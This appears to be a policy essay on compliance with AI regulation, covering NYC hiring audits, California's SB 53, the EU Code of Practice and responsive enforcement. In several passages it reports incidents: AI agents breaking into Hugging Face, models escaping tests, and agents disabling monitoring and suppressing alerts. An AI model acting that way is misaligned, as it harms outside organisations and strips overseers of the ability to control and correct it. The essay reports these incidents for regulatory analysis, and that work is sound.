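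The published audits look suspiciously good. They compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, yet only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

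Employers have a financial reason not to publish audits. The law's fines for a continuing violation are at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an unfavourable audit could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination claim. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that not publishing would cost less. *Null Compliance* can't prove that this explains the missing audits, but the difference between the possible fines and damages is consistent with that explanation.

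Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish terrible results, keep using the tool and still comply. Illinois has a more direct rule for hiring. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required notices and also prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law gave employers little reason to worry. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17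 possible violations among the same companies.

The agency relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Most applicants would have had trouble complaining anyway, because they couldn't know whether a tool had scored them. The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

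SB 53 applies above fixed levels of computing and revenue, so frontier developers will find it harder to claim that it doesn't cover them. But their frameworks contain many conditions that only they can assess, like the ones behind the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think. If a safeguard is missing, outsiders often can't tell whether the company broke its promise or decided that the condition had not been met. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by making developers record each decision, with the evidence for it, before release.

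## Do firms comply more with rules they helped to write or think fair?

A company that had no say in a rule may feel no duty to follow it, and may put more effort into getting around it than obeying it. If that is common, companies should be more likely to go through the motions or exploit loopholes under a code drafted by outsiders, like the EU's, than under California's law, which lets developers write their own frameworks. Consulting companies before setting a rule could then be an easy way to improve compliance, but it could also let them weaken the rule.

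### Why people obey laws they dislike

In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed people in Chicago about the law, the police and the courts. He called an authority legitimate when people see it as proper and just, and so follow its decisions out of obligation rather than fear. Those who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and their belief in that legitimacy mattered more than how likely they thought they were to get caught.

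How legitimate people considered the authorities depended heavily on how the authorities had treated them, including whether officials listened, applied the rules evenly and showed respect. Psychologists call this procedural justice. A driver who gets a fair hearing and still has to pay the fine may leave with more respect for the court than a driver whose letter the court never read.

Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian social scientist, developed a related idea while studying taxpayers. She describes five "motivational postures", or attitudes that people take towards an authority. Committed taxpayers believe in the system and want to do the right thing. Others capitulate, going along without enthusiasm. Resistant taxpayers think the tax office is unfair and push back, while disengaged ones have stopped caring what it wants. Game-players treat the law as a puzzle and look for ways to bend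 it to their advantage. Game-playing is an attitude, so a game-player may never break a rule or cheat on a test. People can hold several postures at once.

Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, studied small businesses in New Zealand. They concluded that fair treatment can reduce resistance, because resistance is a grievance about how the authority does its job. Game-playing and disengagement are harder to change, because people with these attitudes question why the authority exists. A company that complains loudly about a regulator may therefore be easier to win over than a polite one whose lawyers look for loopholes in the rules.

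Threats can make attitudes worse. Braithwaite and Reinhart (2013), in *Deterrence, Coping Styles and Defiance*, found that the threat of punishment could improve tax compliance or undermine it, depending on whether taxpayers responded by thinking about what was right or by feeling oppressed. But taxpayers who thought punishment was likely evaded less over time, so threats can still deter evasion despite the resentment they cause.

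A corporation's managers can feel respected or oppressed, but the corporation itself can't. Managers also answer to shareholders, and the person who felt respected at a meeting with the regulator may not decide when to launch a product.

### Asking Vietnamese factories what they think

Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, tested the idea on firms. In 2014 Vietnam's labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. The researchers worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which has close ties to the government, to visit 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi. They randomly assigned each firm to one of three groups:

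- 388 firms watched a video about the chamber's general efforts to pass on businesses' views.
- 295 firms received the draft regulation and a list of 11 important clauses, and watched a video explaining them.
- 517 firms received all of this and also answered questions about what each clause would cost, how good it was and how to improve it.

About 13 months later the chamber offered all the firms a free visit from a chemical safety expert, who would advise them on the regulation and judge how well they already complied. The experts didn't know what the experiment was testing. About 30% of each group had dropped out by then, which left 830 firms.

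Firms that had been able to comment came to think better of the regulators. The share agreeing that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them rose from 50% to 73% in this group and from 52% to 69% among the other firms. Firms that had been able to comment were also 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to let the expert onto the factory floor. Across all firms, 38% refused.

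The result for compliance itself is less certain. The experts couldn't inspect firms that refused entry, so Malesky and Taussig counted those firms as complying with nothing. On that assumption, the opportunity to comment raised compliance by 5.5 percentage points, from a base of about 36% of the relevant clauses. But firms that let the experts in complied with 61% of the clauses on average. If consultation only persuaded an extra 9% of firms to let them in, and those firms were typical of the ones inspected, measured compliance would rise by about 5.5 points (9% of 61) without any factory becoming safer.

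Malesky and Taussig tried several ways around this problem. The effect remains statistically significant if they assume that the firms that refused to let the expert in complied with up to 32% of the clauses, and the estimate stays positive up to about 60%. In districts where nearly every firm let the expert in, the effect was about the same size, but with only 207 firms the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Consultation probably made factories somewhat safer, but the evidence that it made firms more open to inspection is much stronger. That evidence still calls for some caution, because the researchers hadn't listed access as a measure of compliance in the plan they registered beforehand.

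### What kind of participation mattered?

Merely telling firms about the regulation didn't help. Firms in the second group were more than twice as likely as those in the first to have heard of the draft, but they were no more willing to let experts in and complied no better.

The invitation to comment also affected firms that made no useful suggestions, and being asked seems to have mattered more than getting a change. Only 28% of invited firms made suggestions clear and substantial enough to affect the regulation, and the government changed it as a direct result in just three cases. When Malesky and Taussig excluded the firms with substantial comments, along with similar firms from the other groups, the estimated effects grew.

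However, every firm in the third group later received a report on how the drafting committee had responded. The researchers sent the same report to 97 randomly chosen firms in the second group, where it made no visible difference, so the report alone can't explain the results. But the experiment doesn't show whether asking firms for their opinion and then ignoring it would work.

A regulator also can't visit every firm. In a separate survey experiment, *How do firms feel about participation by their peers* (Malesky and Taussig, 2019) tested whether consulting some firms could influence others. Learning that other firms had been consulted improved firms' view of the state's authority to regulate, but not their view of the regulation itself.

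The comparison with frontier developers is weak because the effect in Vietnam was largest among small and medium-sized firms, which rarely have any influence over policy there. A frontier developer employs lobbyists and can usually get a meeting with a minister, so an invitation to comment is unlikely to change how its executives see the government. The Vietnamese firms also faced no fine after the visit, whereas an AI developer that lets a regulator in may be giving it evidence to use against the company.

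### American companies that agreed and then sued

American agencies have tried a more ambitious kind of participation called negotiated rulemaking, which Congress endorsed in 1990. An agency forms a committee of regulated companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee tries to agree on a draft before the agency formally proposes the rule. Supporters expected companies would rarely sue over a rule they had accepted.

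Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked court records and found legal challenges to six of the 12 negotiated rules that the EPA had completed. Companies and other groups had challenged about 26% of all EPA rules issued between 1987 and 1991. The figure was 35% for significant rules under two major environmental laws, which are a fairer comparison because agencies don't negotiate over trivial rules. Supporters of negotiated rules had compared them with a widely repeated claim that 80% of all EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced that claim to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it.

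Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules had the same 35% risk of a court challenge as other significant rules, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about one time in five. But supporters had claimed that negotiation cut the risk to 20%, and at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about 2% of the time.

Some of the groups that challenged negotiated rules in court had taken part in the negotiations. The Safe Buildings Alliance, an asbestos industry group, signed the statement that concluded negotiations over asbestos in schools and then challenged the rule in court. Others sued because they had been left out. An association of tank truck companies had no seat on the committee that negotiated a rule on cleaner petrol, and objected when the rule made its members liable for fuel that failed the standard.

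A company can sue over a rule and still obey it. Companies often file a challenge just to meet a legal deadline while they keep talking to the agency. A water suppliers' association did this in 1996 and withdrew its case a few months later.

Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, replied that lawsuits were the wrong thing to measure. In the research they summarised, participants in EPA rulemaking who had negotiated a rule were more satisfied and had learned more than those who had gone through the ordinary process. The difference remained after allowing for how much participants thought the rule benefited their own organisation. Politeness alone can't explain the difference, since 95% of the negotiators also named something they disliked.

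These findings are compatible, because a company can respect an agency more after negotiating with it and still go to court over a clause that would cost it millions. But neither study measured whether companies obeyed negotiated rules better, so the Vietnamese experiment is more useful evidence on compliance.

### Three ways that consultation can raise compliance

Suppose half of AI developers follow a rule requiring four weeks of outside testing, and the other half do no outside testing. The government consults the companies, and a year later all of them comply.

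Perhaps the companies explained that the rule covered even trivial bug fixes, and lawmakers exempted those. The rule now fits the work better, so developers can focus their testing on the models that need it.

Perhaps lawmakers changed nothing, and the companies complied because they felt they had a fair hearing. Tyler described this sense of obligation.

Lawmakers might instead cut the required testing from four weeks to one. The compliance rate would double, but average testing would fall from two weeks to one. This would be capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

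The compliance rate looks the same in all three cases. Looking at which firms improve can help distinguish them, because a change to the rule affects every firm, while a sense of obligation should mainly affect those that took part. The Vietnamese experiment could isolate obligation because the same final regulation applied to all three groups. But it can't rule out capture, because if firms' comments had weakened the regulation, every group would have found it easier to obey.

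Comparing drafts can help identify capture, but it takes expertise. One revision to the Vietnamese regulation let firms provide a water tap instead of a washing basin for workers splashed with chemicals. That looks like a better fit, since a tap serves the same purpose. Another revision reduced the minimum distance between welding and a chemical store from 20 metres to 15, and only a fire safety expert could judge whether workers lost any protection.

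Freeman and Langbein found no sign that negotiation made regulatory capture worse than in ordinary rulemaking. Participants named big business and the EPA itself as the most influential parties in both processes. But smaller groups said they lacked the money and staff to negotiate on equal terms. This problem is likely to be worse in AI, because developers employ many of the people who understand the technology and hold most of the evidence about their own models.

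### Who helped to write the European Code?

Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the EU Code of Practice, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Independent experts chaired the process and wrote the drafts, while companies, academics and civil society groups commented on them. The developers that would have to follow the Code also had their own workshops with the chairs.

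IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen recommended the final Code to companies in July 2025 as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". A critic could quote the same words as evidence of regulatory capture. But the Code goes further than SB 53 in several areas, including outside evaluation and minimum security, so the companies didn't get everything they might have wanted.

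About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Major Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act required. The second complaint is partly about procedure, since Kaplan was objecting that the drafters had used a voluntary code to add duties that legislators had never passed. Meta had the same opportunity to comment as its rivals, so being invited to take part evidently doesn't guarantee that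 a company will accept the result.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The European Commission therefore expects it to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. xAI's choice suggests that developers don't object to outside rules as such. Copyright rules restrict the data that a company can train on, which may cost it more than writing safety reports.

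Companies also had reasons to sign other than thinking the Code fair. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. In Braithwaite's terms, a signatory could be committed, could have capitulated, or could be a game-player that saw an advantage in signing.

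So far, writing a rule doesn't seem to make developers much more committed to it once following it becomes difficult. California went further than Europe in letting developers write the rules, but OpenAI read its own framework narrowly in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and developers have weakened many of their own commitments.

### Why did OpenAI ask for a stricter law?

OpenAI fought SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor to California's SB 53. Accounts differ slightly on its response to SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against the bill, while The Next Web reports that it didn't support the bill until the governor had signed it. In a public letter to the governor in August 2025, OpenAI warned that large companies could absorb the costs of state rules but young companies often could not.

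*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. One concession limited some reportable incidents to those that cause harm, which helped keep the Hugging Face break-in outside the law's reporting requirement.

OpenAI published its request to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, about a month after it admitted its models were responsible for the break-in. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. It had already backed the stricter versions in New York and Illinois as part of a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard.

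The charitable explanation is that OpenAI learned from the incident, which showed that its models could do damage before release. SB 53 hardly addresses that risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind the law, found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that an unreleased model can be dangerous.

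The cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. It said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that already bears such costs gains if the law imposes them on everyone else. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, called this a regulatory "moat", though he thought the rules might also be necessary. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, so unless lawmakers widened the law, it would mainly affect other large companies rather than small start-ups.

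Those companies could also put OpenAI at a disadvantage for being careful. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading developers were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. A company that sincerely wanted to be safer would therefore have a good reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule, so the request fits both explanations.

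OpenAI's behavior without a law would be better evidence of its motives than its request to California. When it made the request, the company hadn't said whether it would monitor models during training if California did nothing. The legislature was also in the last days of its session, so it was unlikely to grant the request soon.

Lawmakers can judge the proposal without knowing why OpenAI made it, but they should read its wording carefully. OpenAI proposed monitoring for attacks on other organisations, which would not cover a model that sabotaged its developer's own safety research. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models getting around internal controls, but lawmakers would have to decide whether developers must report such attempts too.

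### Have companies that signed the Code complied better?

No study seems to compare signatories with companies that refused to sign, and one would be hard to do yet because enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Signatories have published their own accounts, including one from OpenAI, shortly before enforcement began, of how its practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But such an account can't show whether the company does what it describes.

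Individual cases give mixed evidence. OpenAI had signed the Code, yet the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Anthropic, which had signed, and Meta, which had not, disclosed similar breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Meta also said plainly that it had weakened its response to high-risk models, while several signatories described changes to their frameworks less clearly.

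Counting violations would not settle the matter either, although the AI Act imposes the same underlying duties on companies that signed the Code and those that refused. If signatories get lighter scrutiny, the AI Office will find fewer of their violations even if they commit just as many. Companies that already followed most of the Code also had the least to lose by signing, so a lower count might not be a result of signing.

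xAI offers a way around part of this problem, because it accepted one chapter and rejected the others. Researchers could check whether it meets its safety duties better than its copyright and transparency duties, and whether that gap is larger than at companies that signed all three chapters. Comparing duties within the same company would remove many of the differences between xAI and its rivals. It would still leave the possibility that xAI signed the safety chapter because it expected to find that part easier.

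## Should a regulator start with persuasion or with punishment?

When a developer breaks a safety rule, an official can call the company and ask it to fix the problem, or start building a case for a fine. A call is easy and keeps the company talking to the regulator, but a company that expects nothing worse has little reason to comply. A fine gives it a reason, but may also lead it to hide its next problem.

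Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator should normally begin with persuasion and punish the firms that don't respond. Tax, competition and safety agencies in several countries have adopted versions of this idea, although there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests.

### The pyramid of sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite drew enforcement as a pyramid in which the width of each level represents how often the regulator uses it. In their example for an industry that needs a licence, persuasion forms the wide base. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss.

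Suppose a developer promised four weeks of outside testing and allowed only two. The regulator first asks what happened, and if the developer arranges the missing tests, the matter ends. If the developer stalls, the regulator sends a formal warning with a deadline. If the developer misses the deadline, the regulator imposes a fine. If the developer pays but carries on as before, the regulator suspends sales of the model. Whenever the developer starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures.

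The political scientist John Scholz had used game theory to support this approach in the 1980s. A regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years both do better if the firm complies and the regulator is lenient than if the firm evades the rules and the regulator pursues every minor violation. But the firm is tempted to exploit a lenient regulator, and the regulator is tempted to fine a firm that has admitted a mistake. The regulator can discourage evasion by cooperating first, punishing a firm that takes advantage, and forgiving it once it complies again.

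Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, the state approves them, and breaking them is then illegal. SB 53 is close to this, except that nobody has to approve a developer's framework.

### Why does persuasion need a big threat?

A developer that gains $50 million by skipping tests can ignore every request if the worst it faces is a $1 million fine. If the regulator could instead suspend a model that earns $10 million a day, a one-week suspension would cost the developer $70 million. A developer that believes the threat should agree when first asked, so the regulator never has to suspend anything. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite expected the regulators with the harshest powers to be able to act most gently.

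A regulator also needs the penalties in the middle of the pyramid. If it can only shut a company down, it will rarely do so, because closing a business over a late report would be excessive. Companies know this and can safely ignore the threat. Smaller penalties let the regulator show that it is serious before it resorts to the largest one.

A severe penalty also works only if someone monitors compliance. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), a theoretical paper, models a short-sighted regulator that can't commit to keep monitoring. If the penalty doubles, half the chance of getting caught is enough to deter a violation, so the regulator monitors less and violations don't fall.

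### What the regulator has to know

To choose the right level of the pyramid, a regulator needs to know what the company did, why, and whether it has since changed. AI regulators struggle to learn all of this, partly because a company that refuses to run a good test can look much like one that is unable to. A polite company that looks for ways around the rules, which Valerie Braithwaite's work on taxpayers would call a game-player, may also seem more cooperative than an honest company whose lawyer is hostile.

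The regulator can avoid some of these mistakes by judging companies on what they deliver. Handing over complete records by the deadline is better evidence of cooperation than a friendly meeting. Even so, two companies could receive different penalties for the same violation because one responded better. Courts do something similar when they give shorter sentences to people who plead guilty, but the difference will look unfair to the company that pays more.

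Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that where a violation could cause a catastrophe, the regulator may not have time to try persuasion first and may need to start with severe sanctions. They also doubted that a regulator can easily return to persuasion after punishing, since punishment may spoil the relationship on which persuasion depends. The first point applies directly to frontier AI, because a regulator has time to exchange letters about a missing paragraph in a published framework but not about a model that is attacking other organisations.

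### What escalating fines are worth

American air pollution law provides a large test of one part of the theory. The EPA can label a plant with severe or repeated violations a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and larger fines. The plant keeps this status until it resolves all its violations.

The 2018 working paper version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, describes how this worked at a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. The next year it had a minor release much like earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. Extra scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment. It stopped being a high priority violator in 2013.

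Escalation might work better than a flat fine. Suppose a company's plant has a fault that costs $400,000 to repair, and the regulator charges slightly more than that for every year in which the fault exists. The company pays the first fine before it has had a chance to repair anything, then makes the repair to avoid the second. If the regulator instead fines only companies that still haven't made the repair by the second year, the company has the same reason to act but pays no fine. Avoiding that first fine matters when companies fight fines in court or regulators dislike imposing them.

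Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the benefit of escalation in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. They used seven years of records from nearly all the plants in the most polluting American industries to estimate how much plants want to avoid repairs, fines and high priority status. They then simulated other policies. In the simulations, if every violator faced the same fines and the total amount of fines stayed constant, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. Keeping the damage constant without escalation would require 519% more in fines.

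In the working paper's simulations, making fines escalate more steeply had only a small effect. For the average plant, high priority status alone was equivalent to a fine of about $10,900 every quarter, while a repair was equivalent to a fine of about $480,000. A plant would have to expect to keep that status for about eleven years before avoiding it justified the repair, so the larger fines that came with the status probably mattered a good deal.

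These results come from a model of how plants weigh costs, because no regulator has stopped escalating to test the effect. They also concern a simpler policy than the one Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, since the EPA escalates based on a plant's record and doesn't need to judge its attitude. That simplicity is an advantage for AI regulators. A regulator could put a developer on a priority list after a serious violation, then require monthly reports and recheck more of its audit until the developer had fixed every problem. The list would have little effect if the regulator rarely discovered violations.

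### More inspections, or better-chosen ones?

The economists who tested pollution auditors in Gujarat also ran an experiment with the state's own inspectors, described in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra inspections. Each of these plants was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The other 479 plants were inspected as usual.

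In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that the extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections but improved compliance only slightly. They think this was because the extra visits were poorly targeted, going to plants at random. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In the paper's simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

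The regulator reserved most of its penalties for extreme polluters, which random visits were less likely to find. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost plants about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the other group.

This supports giving inspectors discretion, which responsive regulation requires. But the inspectors used their discretion to find the dirtiest plants, and the study doesn't show that they could also tell which managers would respond to persuasion. Even their information about pollution was poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

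The finding is consistent with the success of randomly assigned auditors in the same state, because the two experiments dealt with different problems. Assigning auditors at random stopped plants from hiring lenient ones, but randomly choosing which plants to inspect made no use of what the inspectors knew. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could visit all of them. Its inspectors would need discretion mainly over what to examine once they arrived, such as which models, tests and weeks of logs.

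### Testing the theory on companies

In 2009 Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker published a more direct test of responsive regulation. They used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses to examine how firms had responded to investigations by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. They separated two ideas that Ayres and Braithwaite had combined. One was tit for tat, where the regulator gets tougher or gentler depending on how the firm behaves. The other was restorative justice, where the regulator and the firm discuss the harm and how to repair it. The results only partly supported the theory.

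A survey like this is hard to interpret because the firms described both their own conduct and how the regulator had treated them. A regulator that follows the theory also goes easier on cooperative firms, so gentle treatment and good behaviour would be correlated even if gentle treatment had no effect.

In a 2006 study of the same regulator, Parker had identified a different problem, which she called the "compliance trap". By imposing severe penalties, a regulator tells businesses they have done something seriously wrong, but it needs political support to do this. If business leaders regard the offence as a technicality, they may lobby against the regulator, which then becomes reluctant to use its powers. Europe could face a version of this problem with AI. Washington has already accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign its Code of Practice, and would presumably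 object more strongly to a large fine.

In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined the results of dozens of studies of corporate crime. Single measures, such as a new law or a punishment, had weak or inconsistent effects. The evidence of a reduction in offences was clearest for combinations of measures.

This review, which supporters of the pyramid often cite, is better evidence for having several tools than for starting with the mildest. An agency that inspects, advises and fines firms in the same month is using a combination of tools without following the pyramid.

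Some evidence on deterrence counts against a long period of persuasion. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on American paper mills, while a single fine changed how mills across a state behaved. Ayres and Braithwaite could reasonably reply that warnings work only when firms have seen the regulator go further than a warning. But if so, a new regulator that has never fined anybody can't yet rely on its warnings.

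### Large taxpayers who volunteer their problems

The Dutch tax authority has tried starting with trust with large companies, which, like frontier developers, have skilled lawyers and complicated affairs. In 2005 it began a pilot, with 20 companies, of a scheme it called horizontal monitoring. A company that joins promises to keep internal controls that catch its own tax errors and to tell the authority about doubtful cases before it files a return. In exchange, the authority answers its questions quickly and audits it less afterwards. The scheme later spread to many smaller businesses.

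A committee led by the tax scholar Leo Stevens evaluated the scheme in 2012. It supported the idea but could not tell from the available data whether the scheme made companies pay their taxes more correctly. The United States had begun a similar programme in 2005, and GAO found in 2013 that the IRS had not determined whether the programme was meeting its goals.

Schemes of this kind are hard to evaluate for the same reasons as the EU Code. They attract companies that have little to hide, and participants then get less scrutiny. Auditing a random sample of participants as thoroughly as non-participants would help with the second problem, and the AI Office could do the same with the Code's signatories.

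AI developers would also benefit from early certainty about what a rule requires. Around the time it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI discovered that its own safety framework was ambiguous. Under a scheme like the Dutch one, it could have asked the regulator before the release which reading was right, and the answer would have bound OpenAI afterwards. SB 53 has no procedure for such questions. If California added one, it would have to publish the answers, or the public couldn't know whether the state had agreed to a weaker rule.

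### Europe climbs the first steps

Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. Developers could talk to officials without fear of a fine, though they knew when fines would become possible.

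The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce severe risks. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the office asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release.

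The office didn't send these safety questions to every developer. Virkkunen said it had already been in close contact with some of them for months. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, selecting those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, since companies that ignored an informal request got a formal one. But outsiders can't tell whether the developers it spared had given good answers or had only made a good impression in meetings.

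If a company doesn't answer a first request, the Commission can send a second and then fine it for not replying. It can also evaluate a model, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can do so before release. Before ordering a developer to reduce a risk, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with it, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers there legally binding. The more severe measures are a fine of up to 3% of turnover and the power to take a model off the market.

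On 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over actual incidents before.

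The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in October cover much the same topics as the requests Virkkunen described in August, so they may be the same ones. Either way, the office had asked informally, judged the answer inadequate, and escalated by one step.

Developers may not believe that the regulator can or will use the higher steps. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. A developer that expects to win that argument in court has less reason to give way now. Recalling a popular model would also hurt the European businesses that use it, so the threat of a recall is more believable when customers can switch to an older version.

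The Commission also has few people to carry out its threats. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A small team can manage an enforcement pyramid as long as most companies comply early, because it then has to pursue only one or two difficult cases at a time. If five developers stalled at once, the unit would struggle to evaluate their models and prepare for their lawyers. The EU is adding 38 staff to the AI Office, which should help if enough of them can test models.

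### California's agreement and lawsuit

California began by negotiating with OpenAI. The company started as a charity, so in 2025 it had to satisfy the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who protects charitable assets, before it could reorganise its business. Bonta's office investigated and negotiated for about a year and a half. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions, including that OpenAI would prioritise safety and stay in California. The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

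Persuasion worked here partly because OpenAI wanted Bonta to let its reorganisation go ahead. He could have opposed it in court, which would have been far worse for the company than accepting a safety committee. Once the reorganisation was complete, he lost most of that leverage, and OpenAI would need no comparable approval the following year.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent OpenAI a warning letter on 3 August. They told it to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

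That last request shows how a warning can go wrong when the regulator knows little about the work. Safety frameworks and the EU Code require developers to test whether a model can hack. If OpenAI had stopped these tests but kept developing its models, it would have known less about how dangerous they were. A request to move the tests to computers with no route to the internet, and to let an outsider check them, would have addressed the same danger while letting OpenAI keep testing.

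Bonta opened his own investigation, issued subpoenas and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Besides unfair competition, the suit alleges a public nuisance, a type of claim that Californian cities and counties have used against makers of lead paint. It also seeks civil penalties, which the unfair-competition law caps at $2,500 per violation. Unless the court counts a very large number of violations, the order Bonta wants could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

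OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

The complaint by the California Attorney General's Office, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, the lawsuit is what responsive regulation recommends for a company that doesn't cooperate. If OpenAI's account is accurate, California punished a company that was cooperating, and other developers will learn to tell regulators less.

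Some of what OpenAI disclosed is now evidence against it. As Boone notes, Bonta cites the company's own October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A state can hardly ignore such an admission, but it could promise to treat prompt, complete reports of unintentional failures more leniently, as American aviation regulators do for pilots who report their own mistakes.

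### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has so far only gathered information. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an inquiry that began in the summer. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

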